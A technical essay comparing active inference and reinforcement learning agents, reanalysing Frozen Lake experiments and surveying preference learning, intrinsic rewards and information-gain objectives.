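A Q-learning agent with a table of zeros moves at random if it breaks ties at random, so the gap between 0.00 and 39.94 may come entirely from the tie-breaking rule. Sajid and colleagues set ε to 0 when they evaluated Q-learning in this experiment, so the agent made no random moves that could free it if it got stuck. They describe its behaviour as a deterministic circular policy.

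The other rows suggest that the agents broke ties in a fixed order. When the Frisbee gives a reward and everything else gives zero, Q-learning scores 95.32. If every successful episode took 3 moves and every failure took 15, the average would be 3.56 moves, close to the reported 3.58. In the other three rows where the Frisbee gives a reward, the same calculation matches the reported averages to two decimal places. So in nearly all the failures, the agent must have run out of time, as it would if it kept following a fixed order before it had learned the route. If it had broken ties at random, many early failures would have ended sooner because it fell into the hole.

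The order also seems to have been the same for every agent. If each of the 100 agents had its own randomly chosen favourite move in each cell, about ten of them would have reached cell 6 or cell 8 in every episode, and the average could not have been 15.00 moves.

The Bayesian agent faces the same ties if it believes that all rewards are zero. Its pseudo-code does not specify how to break them. The program may have chosen among equal actions at random, or chance differences among its 50 draws may have made its Q-values slightly unequal. In either case its moves would be close to random, and the comparison with Q-learning would mostly show how the two programs handle ties.

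### Active inference ended more episodes, but no sooner

If the episodes are independent, the active inference agent's average score of 44.00 is about nine standard errors above the baseline, and its average of 8.67 moves is about twelve below. Something other than a uniform random walk produced these averages.

The simplest account of curiosity, that the agent located the Frisbee in its first episode and wandered aimlessly afterwards, does not fit the results. Such an agent would average the same score of 39.5 and 9.14 moves as above, which is closer to the Bayesian agent's result. A mix of direct and random episodes does not fit either. If the agent walked straight to one of the two cells in some episodes, choosing evenly between them, and moved at random in the rest, it would need to walk straight there in 43% of episodes to score 44.00. It would then average about 6.5 moves instead of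 8.67.

If half of the active inference agent's endings were at the Frisbee, it reached an ending in 88% of episodes, after an average of 7.8 moves. The random walker reaches an ending in 79%, after an average of 7.6 moves. The active inference agent therefore ended more of its episodes but no faster, which looks more like lingering and then leaving than like a direct search.

At least two features of the program could be the cause. First, an agent that looks 15 moves ahead has about 1.07 billion possible action sequences, and the paper gives only short examples of the plans the agent scores. If the agent chooses at random from a limited list, some routes can be more common than in a uniform random walk. Second, Sajid and colleagues set the precision of action selection to 2048. If the program multiplies log probabilities by this number, as precision usually does, a difference of a thousandth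 of a nat makes one action almost eight times as likely as another. The little the agent still has to learn about its model could then strongly affect its moves.

A preference for one direction could also raise the score, since the Frisbee was always in cell 6. The Bayesian agents may have had such a bias, judging by their results with a reward. An agent can't tell where the Frisbee is before the first visit, so one that guesses evenly loses half an episode in 100 on average and scores 99.5. The active inference agents scored between 99.47 and 99.58, as expected. The Bayesian agents scored between 99.74 and 99.89, so at least 74% of them would have had to guess right the first time. A tie-breaking rule that favoured the route to cell 6 would explain this. Putting the Frisbee in cell 8 for half of the agents would have removed the problem. A bias is less likely to explain the score of 44.00,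 because the active inference agents showed no sign of one when the Frisbee was rewarding.

### The same flat preferences, a different score

In the first experiment, the active inference agent with flat preferences scored 50.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.70 to 50.35. Tossing a fair coin once for each of the 100,000 episodes would give an interval of almost the same width. The score therefore fits an agent that reached either the Frisbee or the hole in every episode, with equal probability. A random walker limited to 15 moves cannot do this, because it runs out of time in 21% of episodes.

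An agent would score 50 if it walked purposefully to one of the two cells in every episode, but also if it walked randomly with no effective time limit. The number of moves would distinguish the two, but Sajid and colleagues do not report it for this experiment. They describe the agent as showing "dark room" behaviour, which means staying where nothing surprising happens. It preferred the first few cells and eventually strayed far enough to reach an ending, which sounds more like slow wandering than a purposeful search.

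The longer run does not account for the higher score. If the first 100 of the 500 episodes had averaged 44.00, as in the second experiment, the remaining 400 would have needed to average 51.5, which is impossible for an agent that reaches the hole as often as the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues mention only the 44% in their discussion and do not explain the difference, so it is unclear which score represents an active inference agent without preferences.

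### When only the hole matters

With a reward of −100 for the hole and zero for everything else, all three agents scored 0.00 and used all 15 moves. Sajid and colleagues conclude that all three learned to avoid the hole. The result doesn't show this for Q-learning, because that agent got the same figures when there was no penalty, and an agent that is already stuck will also avoid the hole.

The other two agents clearly changed their behaviour. They knew that the hole was in cell 6 or cell 8 but not which, and they gained nothing from the Frisbee, so they avoided both cells and never found out where the hole was.

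The active inference agent only narrowly avoids cells 6 and 8. If neutral and positive scores have a log preference of zero, visiting either cell has an expected penalty of half of ln 5, or 0.80 nats. This is 0.11 nats more than the information the visit brings about the Frisbee's location, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the log preference for the hole were −ln 3 instead of −ln 5, the expected penalty would be only 0.55 nats, and the agent would visit one of the cells. Reducing the penalty by the same proportion would not change the Bayesian agent's best policy.

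### A clearer sign of exploration

Sajid and colleagues also ran an active inference agent 15 times with flat preferences while it learned which observations to expect in each cell. They started its counts for these observations at 5 instead of 100, so it had more to learn. In its first episode, the agent went from cell 1 through cells 2 and 3 to cell 6. It took new routes in the next four episodes, and Sajid and colleagues report that it did not revisit places it had already seen while exploring.

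A random walker completes only about 10% of episodes without revisiting a cell or bumping into a wall, so several such episodes in a row are better evidence of directed exploration than a score of 44. The novelty term also predicts this pattern.

The revised version adds that this behaviour would be impossible to motivate in reinforcement learning, because the learning does not serve to gain reward. Sajid and colleagues accept that a designer could appeal to a reward that might come later, but they call this a heuristic argument. Jin and colleagues and Zhang, Ma and Singla base their guarantees on that possible later reward. None of these 15 runs used a reinforcement learning agent, so they do not show whether one with an exploration bonus would have covered the lake as well.

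### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since compared active inference with reinforcement learning, usually on tasks that have rewards. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) summarizes a growing number of studies in which active inference solves standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as classical algorithms. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) uses Frozen Lake again, but for a different question. Its companion code, biaslab's *UAI-MP-AIF-JAX*, compares several ways for active inference agents to compute beliefs by passing messages through a graph.

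*Planning to Learn* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) compares the agents more closely with Bayesian reinforcement learning by giving them all the same kind of tree search. The agents live in a grid world and must find food, water and sleep. They die if they go too long without any one of these, with limits of 20 to 25 time steps. The resources' locations depend on the season, which has a 5% chance of changing at each step. A hill in the middle of the grid shows the current season but not where the resources are.

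Hodson and colleagues tested four agents:

- a Bayes-adaptive agent, which plans over how its beliefs will change and scores actions by reward alone;
- the same agent with an exploration bonus for states it has visited less often;
- an active inference agent that uses sophisticated inference, the search over future beliefs;
- a new active inference agent, called sophisticated learning, which also imagines how future observations would change its model.

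When the agents knew the seasons and the resource locations, they survived for similar lengths of time, averaging between 71.3 and 77.3 of a possible 100 steps over 100 runs. The differences were not statistically significant. All four agents often climbed the hill first and then went to the nearest resource. Information about the season was useful for finding resources, so even the agents that scored actions by reward alone sought it out.

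The agents then had to learn the resource locations over 120 lives, and Hodson and colleagues repeated this 30 times. On average, the sophisticated learning agent survived about 15 steps longer than the Bayes-adaptive agent, and the sophisticated inference agent about 7 steps longer. The exploration bonus shortened the Bayes-adaptive agent's survival by about 2 steps, because it led the agent to spend time in places it had seldom visited, even if they were empty.

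The best agent often climbed the hill straight after finding a resource, so that it could connect the location with the right season. The Bayes-adaptive agent assigned no value to this. It had not yet learned where the resources were in any season, so identifying the season would not help it reach one.

This is evidence that information gain can help an agent that plans only a short way ahead, but not that maximising reward is the wrong objective. A Bayes-optimal agent that planned across all its lives would also climb the hill, because learning the map now would help it survive later. The comparison does not isolate the effect of information gain either, because sophisticated learning also uses later observations to revise its beliefs about earlier steps, and the Bayes-adaptive agent does not.

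The strength of the preferences also affected the agents' behaviour. Hodson and colleagues set it to 0.1 because this led to moderate exploration in preliminary simulations. In separate runs where the agents knew the resource locations but not how the seasons changed, both active inference agents with a setting of 1 ignored the hill at first and went straight to places where a resource might be.

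## Can an agent learn its own preferences from what it experiences?

An active inference agent with flat preferences has no goal, but its designer can let it learn preferences from experience. Preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent can estimate them from the outcomes it has observed, just as it estimates how slippery the ice is. It comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often.

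### Counting outcomes

The method uses Dirichlet counts, just as a Bayesian agent does to learn where its moves lead. On the lake, the agent keeps one count each for the positive, negative and neutral scores, and its preference for a score is that score's share of the total count. All three counts start at 1, so the preferences are equal at first.

Suppose the agent falls into the hole in each of its first five episodes, and count only the score at the end of each episode:

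| | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts after five falls | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Preference | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |

The agent now prefers the hole to the Frisbee by ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, although nothing good has ever happened to it there. Higher starting counts make this preference grow more slowly. If the counts started at 100 instead of 1, five falls would produce a difference of only 0.05 nats.

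Active inference agents more often use such counts to learn how often each state produces each observation, while the designer fixes which observations the agent prefers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes this approach. An agent that learns its preferences also learns whether to look for the Frisbee, rather than only where to find it.

Learned preferences affect behaviour, which then affects the next counts. Suppose the agent knows where the Frisbee and the hole are and always walks to one of them. It has nothing left to learn about their locations, so the expected free energy of each trip depends only on the preferences. With a temperature of 1, the softmax rule then gives

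$$P(\text{hole}) = \frac{n_{\text{hole}}}{n_{\text{hole}} + n_{\text{Frisbee}}}$$

where $n$ stands for the counts. The first trip is a coin toss. After one fall, the agent returns to the hole with a probability of 2/3, and after five falls with a probability of 6/7. The first five trips all end in the same place a third of the time, compared with a sixteenth for five fair coin tosses.

This process is called Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of trips that end in the hole eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Lower temperatures make the outcome more extreme. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent chooses between the two places in proportion to the squares of their counts. Its first five trips then all end in the same place 65% of the time. Eventually it goes to only one of the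 places, and which one depends on chance in the early trips.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) provides some evidence that preferences affect experience, which is one half of this loop. In its simulations of agents with bodily needs, the rule for learning about the environment did not use preferences. Changing the preferences still changed what the agents learned, because the agents visited some states less often.

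### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid and colleagues tried preference learning on the nine-cell lake. In a first set of 10 runs, the agent learned only its preferences. In some runs it repeatedly fell into the hole and came to seek it out, while in others it repeatedly found the Frisbee and came to seek that instead. They describe the agent that sought the hole as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". Sajid and colleagues do not report how many runs had each outcome.

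Sajid and colleagues' agent kept separate counts for each time step. Once it fell into the hole, it could not leave and went on observing the negative score until time ran out. With a single set of counts, a fall on the third of 15 moves would have added 13 to the count for the hole in one episode. Keeping the counts separate let the agent learn preferences that varied by time step. In the illustrated runs, it had a strict preference for the hole or the Frisbee at the fourth time step, the earliest it could reach either.

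In another 10 runs, the agent also learned which observations to expect in each cell. At first, every cell attracted the agent because all of them were unfamiliar. After five episodes, the agent went straight to the hole. The starting counts, 5 for the observations and 1 for the preferences, made this result more likely. A single observation doubles a count of 1 but raises a count of 5 by only a fifth, so the agent's preferences settled before its knowledge of the lake did.

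The paper is inconsistent about these runs. It first describes the agent as hiding in the hole, but then says the learned preferences favour plain ice for three time steps and the goal after that. Either outcome would illustrate the feedback loop. The experiment shows that an agent can acquire a goal this way, but it has too few runs to show how often the goal will be one a designer would want.

### Pepper

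Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the idea to images and larger worlds. Their method, Pepper, has two stages:

1. A neural network learns a model of the environment, which compresses each image into a hidden state and predicts what will follow. The researchers then freeze the network.
2. The agent acts for one episode, choosing actions by expected free energy with its current preferences. When the episode ends, it adds what it experienced to its counts, and the new preferences guide the next episode.

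The counts can refer to the model's hidden states or to the reward signal, which the agent treats as just another observation. All counts start at 1.

The main test used FrozenLake maps of 16×16 cells, with the usual reward removed. Ten agents each played 50 episodes of 50 moves. The map stayed the same, changed every 40, 20 or 10 moves, or changed after every move. The paper labels these 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility.

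To measure exploration, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues compared an agent's routes in different episodes using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a position on one route and the nearest position on the other. On the nine-cell lake, the distance between the route through cells 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the route through cells 1, 4, 7 and 8 is 2, because cell 3 is two cells away from the nearest cell on the other route. Repeating a route gives a distance of 0.

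When agents learned preferences over hidden states, the distance rose and then fell as the map changed more often. On a constant map, the agents stayed in a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. The distance was greatest when the map changed every 20 moves, and these agents tended to take long paths away from the start. When the map changed after every move, the agents' behaviour was repetitive again. Whatever the map looked like, they walked directly to one of two locations they had learned to prefer, depending on where they started.

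The left side of the curve is weaker evidence than the right. On the constant map, agents always started in the same place, but on the changing maps they started somewhere new in each episode, which can increase the distance by itself. An agent that stood still in cell 3 in one episode and in cell 7 in the next would have a distance of 2.8 without exploring anything. The fall at the highest level does not have this problem, since those agents also had varied starts. But the map there changed ten times as often as at the level below, so the experiment does not show exactly where the turning point is.

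The inverted U also depended on long memories. In a further test, five agents each kept only the preferences from their last five episodes, and exploration increased slightly with the rate of change without later falling. Preferences over the reward signal gave a less distinct pattern, because most of the map was neutral tiles and most agents learned to prefer those.

The second test, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. Three agents saw it as 32×32-pixel images. In the changing version, the floor alternated between its original pattern and a random one every 10 moves. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the agents accumulated counts for grey walls, the small number of possible states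 and a model that predicted the room well. The walls, unlike the floor, also never changed, which made them easy to see repeatedly.

### How reward-free is Pepper?

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues describe Pepper as reward-free during and after training. In the main text, they write that the model learned from the moves of a random policy, but in the appendix they write that they used Plan2Explore, a method that rewards the agent for reaching places where several learned models disagree.

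If the appendix is right, the agent maximised a reward of its own during the first stage, and Pepper is reward-free only in Jin and colleagues' sense of the term. The difference also affects how much of the results can be credited to preference learning. In 50 moves on open ice, a random walker typically ends up only about seven cells from its start, while an agent with a disagreement bonus has a reason to go further. The paper warns that without a good model, Pepper's learned preferences may not match the observations. A designed exploration reward may therefore have helped produce the model that the second stage depends on.

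### A habit or a goal?

Sajid and colleagues define an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it over time by minimising free energy. They say that hole-seeking agents do this, even if an observer finds the behaviour inappropriate. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the Frisbee would still call it a failure.

Consistency alone is a low standard, because a Q-learning agent that bumps into the left-hand wall 15 times in every episode also meets it. Only the requirement to minimise free energy excludes this agent, and that requirement concerns how the agent works, not whether its behaviour is useful.

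One can also object that the agent has merely formed a habit. Some psychologists model habits as "value-free", meaning that they grow stronger with repetition whatever the consequences. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the rule

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha_H (A_H - H)$$

where $H$ is the strength of the habit, $\alpha_H$ the learning rate and $A_H$ its upper limit. The counting rule for preferences has almost the same form. If $N$ is the total of all counts before an observation, the preference $p$ for an outcome changes by

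$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{1}{N+1}(x - p)$$

where $x$ is 1 if the outcome has just occurred and 0 otherwise. Neither rule contains any term for whether the result was good. People seem to learn partly in this way. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* finds evidence that its participants' habits depended only on how often they had repeated a sequence of actions. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, a similar bias reduced the influence of goals as people repeated their behaviour.

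But a habit is tied to actions, whereas the agent's counts are tied to outcomes. Experimenters distinguish habits from goals by making an outcome less valuable after training. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* recounts that extensively trained animals keep acting as before. A similar test for the lake would be to train a hole-seeker with the hole in cell 8, then move the hole to cell 6 and let the agent discover the change. An agent acting from habit would return to cell 8, while one pursuing a goal would go to cell 6 by a route it had not practised. Sajid and colleagues kept the hole in one place in these runs, so their results fit both explanations. The agent plans its moves afresh, which suggests that it would go to cell 6. The Pepper agents that walked to the nearer of two preferred places from different starting points also behaved more as if they had a goal.

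The agent therefore appears to have a real goal, because it can find new ways to reach the same outcome, but it acquired this goal the way people acquire habits. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) summarises an earlier active inference account of habits, in which an agent learns them by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. That agent repeats actions that once served a goal, whereas an agent that starts with flat preferences has no such goal and may end up repeating something that happened by chance.

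Sajid and colleagues have a better argument for treating frequent outcomes as good ones. An outcome that an agent can keep reaching is compatible with its continued existence. This is plausible for animals, since one that fell through the ice and drowned could not fall again. But on the lake, the designer puts the agent back in cell 1 after every fall, so frequency no longer indicates survival. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that a system's valuations are its own only if they depend on its persistence, and that most current machine models optimise valuations set from outside. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts active inference among the approaches that move towards agent-centred evaluation, but finds that standards arising from an agent's own organisation have not yet been achieved.

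Sajid, Tigas and colleagues warn that a designer who gives up the reward function loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where somebody has to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles, unless the agent first acquires precise preferences under supervision. On the lake, a designer could give the agent a goal from the outset by starting the count for the Frisbee at 1,000, so that a few falls would make no difference.

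### Preferences learned from experts

Another way to keep control is to have the agent count someone else's outcomes instead of its own. If an expert fetches the Frisbee five times, the counts become 6, 1 and 1, and the agent prefers the Frisbee to the hole by the same 1.79 nats.

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) replaced counts with a neural network, trained on 5,000 pairs of successive observations to predict which observation an expert would reach next. The agent's preference then depends on its current situation, which helps when it has to move away from the goal first. In MountainCar, one of their tasks, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent gets credit for backing up if it prefers what the expert would see next, but not if it simply prefers to be near the top.

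Shin and colleagues turned these preferences into a reward, added a term for information gain and trained agents with standard reinforcement learning. On MountainCar, agents with a fixed preference for the goal learned very little, while those with the expert's preferences succeeded. The method also did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, on both tasks where they compared the two. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their method on MountainCar and better at balancing a pole on a cart. The information gain term made no significant difference, perhaps because the agent had already learned where to go from the demonstrations. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that training was unstable.

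They also distinguish their aim from that of Sajid and colleagues, whose agent learns preferences from its own interaction with the environment. In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm learns preferences from both five expert demonstrations and its own successful attempts. It receives the task's reward minus a "preference regret", the amount by which the reward it predicts for the preferred states exceeds the reward it predicts for its own states. A small bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

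The robot succeeded 88% of the time on average across 32 tasks, such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The strongest competing reinforcement learning method, which also used the demonstrations, averaged 52%. Copying actions from the expert and from the robot's own successes reached at most 44%. The team ran each method only four times per task, but the gap is large.

Counting only successes would keep an agent on the lake from learning to seek out holes, because falls would never enter the counts. But this requires a definition of success, which the task's reward provides in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, so the robot learns how to reach a goal it already had.

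### Rewards and punishments that the agent generates

An agent could also judge outcomes by their effects on itself. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, built an agent that receives only observations, including simulated pain and energy levels, and has to work out which events are good. It predicts its next observations and tracks how wrong it was over the following $K$ steps. If $n_k$ is the size of the error at step $k$, the agent scores what happened by

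$$C = 1.35\,(n_1 - n_K) - 0.38\,\bar n - 0.75\,\max(n_K - n_1,\,0)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average error from the second step on. Errors of 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2.13, and errors of 1, 2 and 3 give −5.15. The agent counts it as good when its observations become predictable again after a disturbance, and as bad when they do not. It subtracts the score for doing nothing, learns to predict the difference and uses the prediction as its reward.

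In one of Li's tests, taking medicine caused the same immediate rise in pain whether it helped or harmed, and a small visual pattern showed which it would do. The agent learned to value the medicine when it helped and avoid it when it harmed. It also learned to avoid an anaesthetic that reduced pain at once but had bad consequences later. An agent rewarded for immediate reductions in error took the anaesthetic every time.

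Li then hid the rewards of two standard tasks from the agent and used them only to evaluate it, with 30 random seeds:

| Source of the agent's reward | CartPole score | Taxi score |
|---|---|---|
| Li's internal score | 243 | 7 |
| Prediction error | 81 | −1,263 |
| Random network distillation | 62 | −1,283 |
| None (always zero) | 9 | −772 |

In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Taxi it picks up and delivers a passenger, which Li's agent did in 99.9% of evaluations. These results are much better than those from novelty alone. But a preference for recovery suits CartPole unusually well, because recovering from a disturbance is nearly the task itself.

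The agent learns which events lead to recovery, but it did not learn to prefer recovery. Li set that preference in advance with a fixed formula, and says explicitly that the agent has an internal evaluation but no environmental reward. The best-ranked action stayed the same in more than 92% of cases when Li changed the size of the coefficients but kept their direction, and it changed in every case when Li reversed their signs.

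*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) has a similar but less direct dependence. Its agent learns from a hidden state of "pain", but it infers that state from its own "happiness", which is already a reward signal. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that organisms in nature aren't given a reward function either, and that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences in them. It adds that the internal objectives researchers have designed so far each fail in characteristic ways, and proposes combining objectives with different weaknesses.

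## Do preferences give an agent anything that a reward could not?

Shin and colleagues turned an expert's preferences into a reward and trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on it. Designers can do the same with any preference distribution over outcomes, and can also turn any reward into preferences. If these conversions lost no information, active inference and reinforcement learning would differ only in notation, and something else would have to explain why they behave differently on a lake without reward.

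### Converting a reward into preferences and back

To turn a reward $R$ into a preference distribution, a designer exponentiates it and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p_C(o) = \frac{e^{\lambda R(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} e^{\lambda R(o')}$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preferences. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p_C(o) = \lambda R(o) - \ln Z$, so log preferences can serve as a reward. With $\lambda = 1$, rewards of 4 for the Frisbee, 0 for plain ice and −4 for the hole become log preferences of −0.02, −4.02 and −8.02. Every number drops by $\ln Z$, or 4.02, so the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them stay the same.

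This drop is harmless if all plans have the same number of steps, but it changes the goal in a lake where episodes end early. A reinforcement learning agent that used these log preferences as its reward would lose 60.3 by wandering on the ice for 15 moves and only 16.1 by walking straight into the hole. Even flat preferences become a penalty of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, for every move, so the agent would try to end the episode as soon as possible. The designer has to add $\ln Z$ back to recover the original task. An active inference agent avoids the problem because it compares plans of equal length and expects to keep observing a score after entering cell 6 or cell 8.

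### Matching a distribution

Even after a correct conversion, the two kinds of agent use the numbers differently. A reward maximiser looks for the highest average reward. An active inference agent tries to make the outcomes it predicts resemble its preference distribution. If it can see the whole state and already knows the transitions, its expected free energy for one step is

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,p_C(s)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p_C(s)\big] - H\big[q(s \mid \pi)\big]$$

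The first term on the right is the reward part. The second favours plans with varied outcomes.

Suppose an active inference agent in cell 1 has a preference of 60% for cell 2 and 40% for cell 4. It can walk to cell 2 with certainty, or slide on a slippery patch that takes it to cell 2 with probability 60% and to cell 4 with probability 40%. Walking has a $G$ of 0.51 and sliding has a $G$ of 0, so the agent chooses the lower $G$ and slides. An agent that used the log preferences as rewards would walk, because its expected reward is −0.51 for walking and −0.67 for sliding. If the designer multiplies the log preferences by more than about 4 and renormalises them, the active inference agent walks too.

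No reward of the kind that Bowling and colleagues studied can produce this preference for variety. If the agent's preferences for cells 2 and 4 are equal, reaching either one with certainty has a $G$ of 0.69, while an even gamble between them has a $G$ of 0. The agent is indifferent between the two cells but strictly prefers the gamble. This violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

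Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, worked out what takes the place of a fixed reward. They consider agents that choose each action after seeing the current state, and they hold the agent's model constant while it plans. The agent can then use reinforcement learning methods, but its reward for arriving in a state $s'$ is

$$\text{expected log preference in } s' - \ln q^{\pi}(s') - 1$$

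where $q^{\pi}(s')$ is the probability that its current policy takes it there at that step. If the agent prefers cells 2 and 4 equally but goes to cell 2 in 90% of cases, arriving in cell 4 gives 2.20 more reward. As it goes to cell 4 more often, the difference shrinks, and at even odds it vanishes. A fixed reward would either leave the agent indifferent or send it to one cell every time.

Milosevic and colleagues therefore solve a series of ordinary problems, recomputing the reward after every change of policy. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. They have no such guarantee for an agent that also updates its model between rounds, because its policy then affects the data it collects and therefore the model it plans with.

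### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Lancelot Da Costa, Noor Sajid and colleagues ask when an active inference agent acts as a perfect reward maximiser. They assume the agent knows the transitions and rewards and plans a finite number of steps ahead. They then let $\lambda$ go to infinity, so that all of the preference falls on the outcomes with the highest reward. In this limit, any difference in expected reward outweighs the entropy term. Entropy matters only among plans that tie for the highest expected reward, where the agent takes those that leave its future states most varied.

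But if every reward is zero, $\lambda R$ is zero no matter how large $\lambda$ is. All plans then tie on reward, so the tie-breaker alone determines which one the agent chooses.

Even with an unlimited $\lambda$, the standard scheme is sure to choose the best action only if it plans a single step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the Frisbee is in cell 5 and worth 1. From cell 1, sliding takes the agent to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability. To reach the Frisbee, it then has to move down from cell 2 or right from cell 4. It can also take a two-move route to a certain reward of 0.6. The plans "slide, then down" and "slide, then right" each succeed half the time, so both are worth 0.5 and the agent takes the certain reward. An agent that postponed the second choice until it saw where it had landed would always get the Frisbee. The standard agent would also replan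 after sliding, but its scores don't account for this, so it never slides.

Sophisticated inference, which searches over future beliefs, removes this fault. It works backwards from the last step and assumes at each stage that the agent will choose well later. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited $\lambda$, this method finds the reward-maximising policy for any finite number of steps.

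### How far from Bayes-optimal?

Wei compared active inference with a Bayes-optimal agent at ordinary values of $\lambda$, treating the agent's belief $b$ about the hidden state as the state of a decision problem. Minimising expected free energy then amounts to maximising a reward on beliefs, the expected log preference plus the expected information gain, IG. The active inference agent predicts its next belief as if it would observe nothing in between. The Bayes-optimal agent's reward includes only the expected log preference, but it predicts correctly how observations will change its belief.

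To separate the two differences, Wei adds a third, "open-loop" agent, which has the faulty prediction and no information term. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, the fault misjudges the value of one step by at most $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{IG}}$. When there is nothing to learn, the fault therefore does no harm. The main theorem limits how much discounted reward each agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one:

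$$\text{open-loop loss} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I$$

$$\text{active inference loss} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the average information gain of the Bayes-optimal agent, $\epsilon$ measures how badly the open-loop agent underrates the Bayes-optimal agent's choices, and $C$ limits how much more often the other agents reach a given belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does. The information term lowers the limit only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the lake's largest log preference, which has a magnitude of 8.02, it removes about 1.4% of the middle term. A lower limit also doesn't prove that the loss is smaller.

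The assumptions are demanding. Preferences must be strong enough that, on average, an observation improves the agent's prospects by at least as much as it reduces what is left to learn. The active inference agent must not underrate the Bayes-optimal agent's choices more than the open-loop agent does. Every step must also yield at least 2 nats of information, enough to narrow about eight equally likely possibilities down to one. In the nine-cell lake, the agent can learn only 0.69 nats about the Frisbee in total. Wei calls the conditions on the agents' behaviour conservative and introduces the 2-nat minimum partly for mathematical convenience.

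An agent that uses sophisticated inference already predicts its future beliefs correctly, so it would be Bayes-optimal if its objective contained only the reward term. Wei points out that adding the information term means it no longer is.

An active inference agent weights information relative to reward by $1/\lambda$. As its preferences weaken, it gradually gives more weight to information, and when they are flat it seeks only information. A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, loses its objective only when all rewards are exactly zero.

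### A reward for being certain

Reinforcement learning researchers can give an agent the same motive by making the reward depend on the agent's belief, as in problems known as active sensing, or ρ-POMDPs. Wei describes one such reward, equal to minus the entropy of the belief after the next observation, so the reward is highest when the agent is certain.

On the lake, this agent starts with even odds for the Frisbee's location, an entropy of 0.69. If it wanders on the ice for 15 moves, it collects −10.4. If it walks straight to cell 6 or cell 8, it collects −0.69 for each of the first two moves and 0 for the third, a total of −1.39. It therefore goes straight there, even though the environment gives no reward. From the next episode on, it already knows where the Frisbee is, so all its plans score the same. An active inference agent with flat preferences and a low temperature behaves the same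 way.

So the claim that only active inference explores without reward fails whether or not a reward may depend on beliefs. If a reward may depend only on the latest observation and action, the reward for certainty does not count, and the sensing agent also explores without reward. If a reward may depend on beliefs, the sensing agent has one, but so does the active inference agent, because its information gain is a reward on beliefs in Wei's formulation.

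A reward for certainty can still lead to different behaviour from a reward for learning. Suppose one action moved the Frisbee to cell 6 or cell 8 at random, and another revealed its location. An agent rewarded for information gain could alternate between the two forever and earn 0.69 nats each time. An agent rewarded for certainty would never move the Frisbee, because that would make the agent uncertain of its location. Relatedly, Wei expects the certainty reward to cause less distraction because it is convex in the belief, and so favours sharp beliefs, whereas the reward in expected free energy is concave.

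### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

The argument for active inference is that its objective includes curiosity from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues argue that a single objective covers both exploring and exploiting, so designers don't need to add ad hoc exploration terms. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as a union of two established theories, Bayesian decision theory for choosing the best expected outcome and optimal experimental design for choosing the most informative observation. Both parts are measured in the same unit, the nat.

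Even with a common unit, the designer still has to choose the weight. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, observe that the core theory doesn't specify the exchange rate between information and reward. That rate, $\lambda$, plays the same role as the size of an exploration bonus.

Tschantz and colleagues also tested a related objective without any reward, in a simulated maze called Ant Maze. After 35 episodes, averaged over four runs, their agent had covered substantially more of the maze than one that moved at random. They made no other comparison in this maze. An agent that sought out uncertain transitions, which they had included in their tests with rare rewards, would have been a more informative baseline.

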